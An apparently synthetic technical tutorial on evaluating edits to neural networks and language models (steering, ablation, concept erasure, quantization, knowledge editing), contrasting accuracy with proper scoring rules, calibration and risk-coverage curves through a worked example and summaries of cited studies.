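# Evaluating Model Interventions with Proper Scoring Rules and Calibration

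## Classifiers, interventions on their representations, and a running example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most modern classifiers, including large language models, assign a probability to each category. An intervention (or edit) is a deliberate change to a trained model's activations or weights. Researchers intervene to change a model's behaviour or to find out what some part of it does, and they judge the result by comparing the model's predictions before and after. They usually compare accuracy, the share of inputs whose predicted class is the true one. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so an intervention can make a model much more or less confident while leaving accuracy unchanged.

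Meteorologists and statisticians faced the same difficulty in grading probability forecasts, and their tools also apply to edited neural networks. A proper scoring rule is a loss on forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. To use either tool on an edited network, we need to know where the network's probabilities come from and how different edits change them.

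### From representation to decision

A neural network turns its input into a representation, a vector h of internal activations, and computes its output from that vector. For a yes-or-no question the last step is short. The output layer holds a weight vector w and a number b, and forms the logit

z = w·h + b.

The logistic function converts the logit z into the probability of the positive class, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equivalently, z is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2.2 to 0.9, and a logit of −2.2 to 0.1. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the classifier should predict "positive" when p exceeds 0.5, or equivalently when z exceeds 0.

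The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, which here are the inputs with z = 0. Their representations lie on a flat surface perpendicular to w. The margin is the gap between the leading class and the runner-up, and its scale must be specified. It is |z| in logits and |2p − 1| in probability, so an input with p = 0.9 has a margin of 2.2 logits, or 0.8 in probability.

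Adding the same amount to a logit changes the probability by different amounts, depending on where the probability starts. Adding 2 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.9986. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit scale for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The components of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, so a component can easily shift the gap between two logits by a set amount, but its effect on a probability depends on the other components' outputs.

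A language model is the same kind of classifier with more classes. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each position, the model's layers add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the final steps. The model applies LayerNorm to the last residual-stream vector, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, to get one logit per token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The small version of GPT-2 has 50,257 classes and a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers.

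Often only two of the tokens matter, say "True" and "False". The log-odds between them are z_True − z_False = (w_True − w_False)·h, where h is now the normalised vector. This is the two-class classifier again, with the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix as w. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, a single-author preprint on six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, scored answers this way, adding up each answer's probability over its spellings, taking the difference of the logarithms, and averaging over both orders in which the prompt could name the options. Laubrock left out of the statistical comparisons any condition in which the two answers together received less than 30% of the model's probability. That seems sensible, since log-odds between two words that a model would hardly ever produce are weak evidence about its behaviour.

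### Ways of intervening

Steering adds a vector to the representation while the model runs. In the notation of *OPIUM* (2026), h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength, and the weights don't change. The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs only one pair of prompts, and v is the difference between their activations. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged such differences over many pairs, each made of the same multiple-choice question with opposite answer letters. They tested a vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction and modification) on Llama 2 13B Chat. Adding it raised the probability of the answer letter that matched the behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it instead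 lowered the probability to 0.45. Newer steering methods, including some in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), rotate the representation, learn a subspace to edit, or vary the strength from token to token.

Ablation removes a component of the representation. If u is a unit vector, the component of h along it is u·h, and the edit h − (u·h)u sets that component to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the component with its average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Clamping generalizes both edits, using h + (c − u·h)u to set the component to any chosen value c. Stolfo and colleagues clamped single neurons, holding each at its mean and recomputing the output.

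Concept erasure removes information about a concept, such as a person's gender, from a representation while changing the rest as little as possible. A common standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept achieves lower loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same mean representation. Its method, also called LEACE, rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, projects out the subspace that covaries with the concept, and then undoes the rescaling. Among affine edits that achieve linear guardedness, it makes the smallest change in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main global eraser and also describes a successor, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the representation and the label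 of the main task.

Activation patching overwrites part of the representation with activations from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with some activations replaced by the saved ones, and looks at the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, any change in these logits comes from information about the landmark and not, for instance, the language of the sentence. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. The activations can also come from a different model. Laubrock patched between versions of one model from before and after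 fine-tuning, using identical prompts.

Weight editing changes the model itself, so the effect persists without any intervention at run time. It can be narrow, as in knowledge editing, where researchers alter selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular factual question, or broad, as in fine-tuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions a counterpart to steering in which researchers add vectors to the weights, or subtract them, instead of doing so to the activations. If an edit changes only w and b, the representation h stays the same, but the model computes its output from h differently.

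### The frozen output layer and the retrained probe

Suppose an intervention has changed h into h′. We can keep w and b and compute w·h′ + b, which gives the behaviour of the edited model. We can also train a probe, a small new classifier, to predict the label from h′ without using w and b. The probe measures how much information about the label a new classifier can still extract from h′. It is easy to run one of these tests and report a conclusion that requires the other.

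For example, steering just before a linear output layer shifts every input's logit by the same amount, α(w·v), which may push many inputs across the decision boundary. Yet a new probe with weights w and intercept b − α(w·v) reproduces the old logits exactly, so the edit has destroyed no information. Conversely, an edit confined to directions perpendicular to w doesn't change the frozen layer's output, even if it removes information a new probe could have used. Steering along such a direction therefore leaves the output unchanged, however large α is.

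Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, consider output layers with many classes. They split the representation h into a part in the span of the rows of the output matrix W and a part in W's null space. W maps the second part to zero, so only the first affects the prediction. One of their networks sorts images into 100 classes from a representation of 192 numbers, so at least 92 dimensions of that representation cannot affect the output. They add that the null-space part is not guaranteed to contain anything useful.

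Laubrock's test of negation, which did not edit the models, shows how much a probe's results can differ from a model's own answers. The test used 748 pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock trained probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up each network, and compared them with the models' answers using d′, which measures how well a set of scores separates true statements from false ones. A d′ of 0 is chance, a negative value means the order is reversed, and 4.54 was the maximum with this many pairs. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, before any assistant training, the probes reached 4.54, but the answers reached only −0.88 in Apertus and 0.80 in OLMo 2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, raised d′ for the answers to 4.54 in Apertus and 3.36 in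 OLMo 2, while the probes stayed at 4.54.

Laubrock applied a probe trained on the plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India.") to the negated ones, and it ordered them the wrong way round (−1.43 in Apertus and −1.28 in OLMo 2). The base models may have been answering according to whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the "not", rather than according to whether the statement was true, though Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. The existing readout in this experiment included the upper third of the network as well as the output layer, so the information could have been lost anywhere between the probed activations and the answer.

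A successful probe shows that the information is present in the representation, but that information may have been easy to get from the input itself. On another task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written chat messages, Laubrock's probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier that used only word frequencies, and no activations, reached 1.73. A good probe score also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. A poor score may reflect too little training data or too simple a probe, rather than missing information.

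### The running example

The calculations use an invented classifier with one logit. It receives 1,000 inputs and predicts "positive" with probability 0.9 for 400 of them, of which 360 are positive. For 100 inputs it gives 0.6, and 60 are positive. For another 100 it gives 0.4, and 40 are positive. For the remaining 400 it gives 0.1, and 40 are positive. In every group the predicted probability equals the observed frequency of positives. The logits for the four groups are, in order, 2.197, 0.405, −0.405 and −2.197.

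The *scaling edit* doubles every logit. It adds (z/‖w‖²)w to h, which moves each input directly away from the boundary, doubling its distance. Doubling a logit squares the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1 (a probability of 0.9 rises to 0.988), and 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4 (0.6 rises to 0.692). Below the boundary, 0.4 falls to 0.308 and 0.1 to 0.012.

Real language models contain neurons that do something close to this, in the opposite direction. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write large vectors into directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, which would have almost no effect if the output layer were purely linear. But the added length raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, and this shrinks all the logits together. To test this explanation, the researchers fixed neurons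 of GPT-2 Small at their mean activation over 25,600 tokens, once with LayerNorm free to respond and once with its scale frozen. Freezing the scale substantially changed the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The model's confidence changes, but its top-ranked token mostly stays the same. The GPT-2 variants in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), which run without LayerNorm, lack this mechanism.

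The *clamping edit* keeps the sign of each logit z and sets its magnitude to 1.658, the logarithm of 0.84/0.16. It does this by adding ((±1.658 − z)/‖w‖²)w to h, where ± takes the sign of z. Every input above the boundary then gets a probability of 0.84, and every input below it gets 0.16, regardless of its original probability. The edit uses 0.84 because 420 of the 500 inputs above the boundary (84%) are positive.

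| Inputs | Truly positive | Original probability | After scaling edit | After clamping edit | Correct decisions, all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.84 | 360 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.692 | 0.84 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.308 | 0.16 | 60 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 360 |

Neither edit moves any input across the boundary, so the classifier makes the same 1,000 decisions each time. Of these, 360 + 60 + 60 + 360 = 840 are correct, which gives an accuracy of 84% for the original model, the scaling edit and the clamping edit.

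## What accuracy misses after an intervention

All three versions of the example classifier have an accuracy of 84%. Someone choosing between them needs to score only the decisions if they will use only the decisions, always at the same threshold and with known costs for each kind of error. If they will use the probabilities themselves, or may change the threshold later, accuracy can be a poor guide because a large change in the probabilities can leave it the same and a small one can change it a lot.

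### When accuracy is enough

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) assigns a penalty of c to each false positive and 1 − c to each false negative, where c lies between 0 and 1, and calls the average penalty the regret, R. If an input is positive with probability p, the expected penalty is (1 − p)c for predicting "positive" and p(1 − c) for predicting "negative". These are equal at p = c, so someone with calibrated probabilities should predict "positive" when p is above c and "negative" when it is below. If c = 1/2, every error has a penalty of 1/2, and accuracy equals 1 − 2R. Accuracy therefore measures the average penalty at a single threshold, 0.5, where both kinds of error are equally bad.

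The edits in the running example can change decisions when the losses are different. Suppose a false positive has a loss of 2 and a false negative a loss of 1, which puts the threshold at 2/3. The original classifier then predicts "positive" only for the 400 inputs at 0.9. It makes 40 false positives and 140 false negatives, for a total loss of 220. Both edits raise the predictions for the 100 inputs at 0.6 above 2/3, so the edited versions predict "positive" for 500 inputs. They make 80 errors of each kind, for a total loss of 240, which is higher than the original's even though they make fewer errors (160 against 180).

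Researchers use accuracy far more often than this condition justifies. Flores and colleagues had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. More than half of the papers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), evaluated binary classifiers by accuracy. Neither the Brier score nor log loss reached 15%.

### Movement that stops short of the boundary

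Accuracy misses both edits in the running example because no input's predicted probability crosses 0.5. The same thing happens when engineers quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. They do this to save memory rather than to alter behaviour, but it is still a deliberate change to the weights, so the same before-and-after comparison applies.

*BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, after compressing it from 16 bits per weight to 8 and to 4. Each version answered 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. Accuracy was 86.07% at 8 bits and 85.92% at 4 bits. The 4-bit model answered only 265 questions (2.9%) differently from the 16-bit original.

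They also measured the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". For comparison, they replaced all the vectors that carry the picture into the 16-bit model with one fixed average vector and recorded how far the gap moved. With only two answers, their score is the shift caused by compression divided by the shift caused by removing the picture. The score averaged 0.009 at 8 bits and 0.076 at 4 bits, over the 8,277 questions where removing the picture made a measurable difference. So 4-bit compression moved the gap, on average, 7.6% of the way to its value without the picture.

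Saha and colleagues give no confidence interval for these averages. The direction of the shift also depended on which image they used for comparison. With a plain gray image instead, the average ranged from −0.042 to 0.004 across three sets of questions. I think this is weak evidence that compression makes the model rely less on the picture, but the scores did change while the answers mostly stayed the same.

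### Flips that cancel

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class an intervention changes. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of answers that go from right to wrong and the number that go from wrong to right. If the two numbers are equal, accuracy stays the same, however large they are.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of inputs that both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. The example classifier gets 160 of its 1,000 inputs wrong. An edit could correct all 160 errors and introduce 160 new ones, leaving accuracy at 84% with a flip rate of 32%. Two models with 60% accuracy might share only a third of their correct answers.

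Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found flips of this kind in language models that are now several generations old. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using up to six quantization methods, and compared their answers on seven benchmarks with those of the 16-bit originals. Accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original models' accuracy. The mildest method, which stored weights at 8 bits and left activations at 16, changed few answers, but the others changed many, up to 13.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table shows some of their results where accuracy hardly changed, including one from a separate test on maths problems.

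| Model | Benchmark | Compression | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | PIQA (everyday physics) | 4-bit | 77.20% | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Yi 6B chat | MMLU | 8-bit | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | MMLU | 4-bit | 63.17% | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Command R+ | GSM8K (maths problems) | 8-bit | 69.52% | 0.00 | 12.43% |

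These percentages leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, so they understate the flip rate as defined above. For Llama 2 70B chat on MMLU, including those changes raises the figure from 5.65% to 8.08%.

Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though most of the original answers are right and a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, which they measure in probability. Llama 2 70B chat had an average margin of 0.758 on the MMLU questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. Compression changes all the probabilities a little, which is more likely to change the leading option when the margin is small. The 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Their figures imply that about 3.2% of all questions went from right to wrong,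 2.4% from wrong to right, and another 2.4% from one wrong answer to another. Half of the wrong answers that changed therefore became right, compared with the third expected by chance.

Dutta and colleagues argue that such flips matter even if accuracy holds, because a compressed model is supposed to replace the original without users noticing. They concede that accuracy may suffice when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark. For evidence of harm, they had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-turn prompts. After 4-bit compression, the score of Llama 2 70B chat fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10, but the score of the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 6.52 to 6.81. They attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's grading, but that noise also makes the losses less convincing.

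Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. They ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Switching to different software, a different number of processors or different hardware changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Rounding errors cause these differences. Computers add numbers at limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result.

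They also found that similar flip rates can have different effects on accuracy. Storing the model in an 8-bit format flipped 8.71% of the answers, about 1,100 from right to wrong and about 1,100 from wrong to right, with no loss of accuracy. Using 8-bit numbers only in the attention computation and its stored intermediate results flipped 9.03%. About 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Kübler and colleagues recommend testing whether more than half of the flips are losses instead of judging a model by its flip rate.

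That is the right test of whether a model got worse. But someone studying an edit also wants to know whether the model now behaves differently, and the natural comparison for that is the flip rate under a plain rerun. A flip rate of 8.71% is good evidence that the model does behave differently, because it is more than three times the highest rate without a change to the model.

Dutta and colleagues claim that the same cancellation affects perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. They added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B chat. With the strongest noise, the share of tokens in a test text that the model ranked first fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, but perplexity stayed at 5.70. This seems possible only if they didn't rescale the noisy probabilities to sum to 1 before scoring them. After rescaling, noise unrelated to the text would raise the expected log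 loss (by Jensen's inequality). Even so, the average log loss can stay the same when an edit improves the predictions for some tokens and worsens them for others.

### Small steps across the boundary

Accuracy can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. Suppose an edit lowers the predicted probability from 0.51 to 0.49 for 100 truly positive inputs out of 1,000 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. Each of the 100 logits falls by only 0.08, but with a threshold of 0.5, all 100 predictions go from right to wrong and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

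The Brier score for a positive input is (1 − p)². For these inputs it rises by 0.02, from 0.49² = 0.2401 to 0.51² = 0.2601. They are a tenth of all inputs, so the average rises by only 0.002. Log loss for a positive input is −ln p, which rises by ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 for each of these inputs and by 0.004 on average.

An edit that instead moves the same 100 inputs from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't change accuracy. It raises the Brier score by 0.024, 12 times as much as before, and log loss by 0.066, more than 16 times as much.

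If a hospital treats only patients who score above 0.5, the small step across the boundary leaves 100 people who need treatment without it, and the fall in accuracy correctly reflects that. But the 10-point fall is a misleading measure of how much the edit changed the model. It is also that large only because the original model was badly calibrated for this group, since all the inputs at 0.51 were positive. With calibrated predictions, 51 of the 100 would be positive, so moving them all to 0.49 would make 51 correct decisions wrong and 49 wrong decisions correct, and accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points.

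### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction uses a model's confidence to decide whether the model answers an input or passes it to a person or another system. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, and should also lower selective risk if confidence is informative. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

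The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. For n inputs sorted by the model's confidence, highest first, it is the average of the error rates on the first input, the first two, and so on up to all n.

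The original example classifier is most confident on the 800 inputs where it predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and its error rate there is 10%. On the other 200, its error rate is 40%. Its selective risk is 10% if it answers only the confident 800 and 16% if it answers everything. With ties broken at random, the expected area under the risk-coverage curve is about 0.106. After the clamping edit, the classifier has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to leave unanswered. Its expected risk is 16% at every coverage, and the area rises to 0.160, although accuracy is still 84%.

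The scaling edit makes the classifier far more confident but leaves the area at 0.106. The curve depends only on which answers are right and how the inputs rank by confidence, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes neither. Any other rescaling that preserves the answers and the ranking also leaves the curve unchanged. The curve therefore does not detect overconfidence, but it does detect when a classifier becomes less able to tell easy cases from hard ones.

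As *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out, the area gives too much weight to errors made at high confidence. With 100 inputs, an error on the input the model is most confident about raises the error rate at every coverage and adds 0.052 to the area, while an error on the one it is least confident about adds 0.0001. The paper proposes averaging the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, instead of the error rate among those it answers. The clamping edit raises this measure from 0.056 to 0.080 for the example classifier, so the two measures agree on the direction here.

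### A thousand edits and an unchanged exam score

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, used the curve to study knowledge editing. Many deployed language models answer using documents that a search system adds to the prompt. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model has to answer from one or the other. Anand tested whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model resolves such conflicts for unedited facts.

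Anand's main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each unedited fact, Anand paired the answer the model gave from memory with a competing answer, and showed the model a passage about the fact. The passage agreed with the model's memory, reported a genuine update, made a plain false claim, or made a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. Anand measured the log-odds between the competing answer and the remembered one. Log-odds further from zero in either direction mean a more confident choice.

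Anand compared several ways of making the edits. LoRA, applied one edit at a time, trains a small set of added weights. A gently tuned version of it gave the cleanest result. MEMIT, applied in batches of 100 edits, uses a formula to compute changes to the existing weights. For comparison, Anand also added random noise to the weights, either matched in size to the edits or much stronger.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area under the risk-coverage curve |
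|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| Strong random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |

With the gentle LoRA, MMLU accuracy did not change, but the spread (standard deviation) of the log-odds across unedited facts fell by 36% when the passage made a plain false claim. Uniformly shrinking the log-odds could produce the same fall, but it would not change the risk-coverage curve. The area under that curve rose by 0.107, so the edits must also have changed which choices the model was confident about, or which it got right. Anand also reports that the error rate in the most confident quarter of choices rose from 0.217 to 0.342, while the overall error rate rose far less. This makes it less likely that one or two confident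 errors account for the larger area.

Signed averages hid part of the change. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the mean shift in log-odds on false passages was −2.70, but the median was −6.06, because the log-odds rose sharply for some facts. The gentle LoRA made the model rely more on its memory (a median shift of −8.47), while MEMIT made it more likely to treat the passage as true (+1.69), yet both raised the area by about 0.10.

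MMLU accuracy and the risk-coverage curve come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that confidence got worse while the same answers stayed equally accurate. MMLU contains exam questions with no documents to weigh. When Anand tested the edited models with a search system that retrieved one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question, accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471 with the gentle LoRA and to 0.454 with MEMIT, so measuring accuracy on the right task would have revealed a problem. Switching to a different metric on MMLU would not have helped much, because the expected calibration error there, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, rose only from 0.2962 to 0.2987.

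The MMLU scores' match to four decimal places is also less impressive than it looks. Every MMLU score Anand reports is a multiple of 0.0025, so the test probably had 400 questions, of which the model got 251 right both times, though not necessarily the same 251. With 400 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2.4 percentage points.

Perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96 after the LoRA edits, an increase of 1.08 nats in log loss per token, so checking this proper score would have shown that the model had changed a lot. But perplexity doesn't explain the harm to selective prediction. The strong random noise raised perplexity to 25.97 and cut MMLU to 0.3725, yet it raised the area under the curve by 0.088, compared with 0.107 for the LoRA edits. MEMIT raised the area by 0.102 with a perplexity of only 11.49. I would not make much of the difference between 0.107 and 0.088, because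 another LoRA setting gave values from 0.104 to 0.124 when Anand reordered the same edits. The evidence is stronger that an edit can leave exam accuracy unchanged and harm selective prediction about as much as noise that severely lowers the exam score.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from 174 of 500 facts, those that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly under three prompt templates. Anand lists only one Qwen run of 1,000 edits with the gentle LoRA. On a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, three orderings of the same edits raised the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Each increase was more than ten times the largest rise under matched noise, so the direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size on Mistral is uncertain by a factor of three.

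## Proper scoring rules and how to choose one

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a predicted probability once the outcome is known, so the loss can change even when an edit changes no decisions. But some intuitive rules reward exaggerated probabilities. One example is a common summary of an edit, the average probability that the model gives to the true class. In the running example, the scaling edit improves this average from 0.760 to 0.820, even though it makes a calibrated classifier overconfident. Under a proper scoring rule, such a change never lowers the expected loss.

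### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let S(p, y) be the loss for a forecast p when the outcome is y, where y is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. If the input is positive with probability q, the expected loss is

L(p; q) = q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every q, no forecast has a lower expected loss than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the name to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good (1952). The paper uses rewards where this section uses losses, so its formulas have the opposite sign.

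The average probability of the true class fails this test. Written as a loss, it is 1 − p for a positive input and p for a negative one. If q = 0.7, forecasting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but forecasting 1 has an expected loss of 0.3.

The Brier score has S(p, 1) = (1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = p². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

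Log loss has S(p, 1) = −ln p and S(p, 0) = −ln(1 − p). The derivative of its expected value with respect to p is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)),

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss therefore falls until p = q and rises afterwards, so log loss is strictly proper too.

The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and accuracy is 1 minus its average. Accuracy is a proper score, although people often call it improper. If the true probability q is 0.7, every forecast above 0.5 leads to the decision "positive" and has an expected loss of 0.3, while every forecast below 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.7. The true probability is therefore among the best forecasts, as a proper score requires. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 do exactly as well as 0.7, so it neither rewards nor penalizes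 exaggeration.

Whether 0-1 loss is proper depends on how the evaluation code treats ties. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, proves that it is proper for any number of classes when a fixed rule picks one winner from each tie. If the code instead counts a tie as correct whenever the true class is among the leaders, a model that gives every class the same probability is always scored as correct. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but Ahmadian notes that they occur in low-precision arithmetic and when outputs saturate, and some edits cause both.

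### Savage's representation

Every proper rule comes from a convex function. As *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts, McCarthy gave a general characterization for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Savage made proper rules part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery supply a rigorous version of what is now called the Savage representation. For two classes and a convex function G, the loss is

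S(p, y) = −[G(p) + (y − p)·G′(p)].

The expression in brackets is the height at y of the tangent to G at p. Averaging over outcomes replaces y with q, so the expected loss is minus the tangent's height at q. A convex function never lies below its tangents, so this height is at most G(q), and it equals G(q) when p = q. Forecasting p = q therefore always minimizes the expected loss. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches the graph at only one point, so the best forecast is unique.

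The argument also works in reverse. Under any scoring rule, the expected loss of a fixed forecast is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster has the lowest expected loss at every q, so their expected loss follows the lower edge of these lines. That edge is concave, and its negative is the convex function G.

The extra expected loss from forecasting p when the truth is q is the gap at q between the curve and the tangent at p:

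d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)·G′(p).

The divergence that a scoring rule induces is the gap, at the true probability p, between G and its tangent at the forecast q. For the Brier score, G(p) = p² − p and the divergence is (p − q)². For log loss, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and the divergence is the KL divergence with the true distribution first. For 0-1 loss, G(p) = −min(p, 1 − p), whose graph is a V. A tangent to either side of the V touches that side along its whole length, so forecasts on the same side of 1/2 tie.

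If the original model is calibrated, its predictions can replace q. The rise in average log loss after an edit then equals the average KL divergence from the original predictions to the edited ones, as long as the edit depends only on the original probability. Both edits in the running example meet these conditions. If the original model is badly calibrated, an edit can change the predictions a lot and still lower the loss, so a large divergence between the two models is not in itself evidence of harm.

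Gneiting and Raftery also cite Savage's result that if a proper rule's divergence is symmetric in p and q, then on two classes it must be a multiple of (p − q)². Total variation, which on two classes is |p − q|, is therefore not the divergence of any proper rule. It can measure how far an edit moved the predictions, but not the expected penalty for that movement under a proper score.

### A weighted sum over thresholds

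Consider a person who acts on a prediction only if it exceeds a threshold t. As in the discussion of accuracy, let a false positive cost t and a false negative cost 1 − t. The loss from a forecast s is

L_t(s, y) = y(1 − t)·1{s below t} + (1 − y)t·1{s above t},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, credit Schervish with showing in 1989 that strictly proper rules are mixtures of such losses, building on earlier work by Shuford and others.

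The result follows from Savage's formula in two steps. For a positive input, differentiating S(p, 1) = −G(p) − (1 − p)G′(p) gives −(1 − p)G″(p). If a perfect forecast has zero loss, adding up the changes between p and 1 gives

S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − t)·G″(t) dt, for t from p to 1.

The range of integration contains exactly the thresholds above p, at which a positive input is a false negative. In the same way, S(p, 0) is the integral of t·G″(t) over the thresholds below p, at which a negative input is a false positive. Combining the two cases,

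S(p, y) = ∫ w(t)·L_t(p, y) dt, for t from 0 to 1, with w(t) = G″(t).

A proper score is thus the total loss of many people with different thresholds, where w(t) is the weight on people whose threshold is t. Where G has a corner, and so no second derivative, the weight is concentrated at that point.

| Rule | G(p) | Weight on threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | p² − p | 2 |
| Log loss | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 1/(t(1 − t)) |
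| 0-1 loss | −min(p, 1 − p) | 2 at t = 0.5, none elsewhere |

When an edit moves a prediction from p to p′, the losses change only at thresholds between p and p′, so accuracy changes only if 0.5 lies between them. The Brier score has the same total weight as 0-1 loss, but spreads it evenly over all thresholds instead of putting it all at 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery state that, in general, a rule is strictly proper if and only if it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds.

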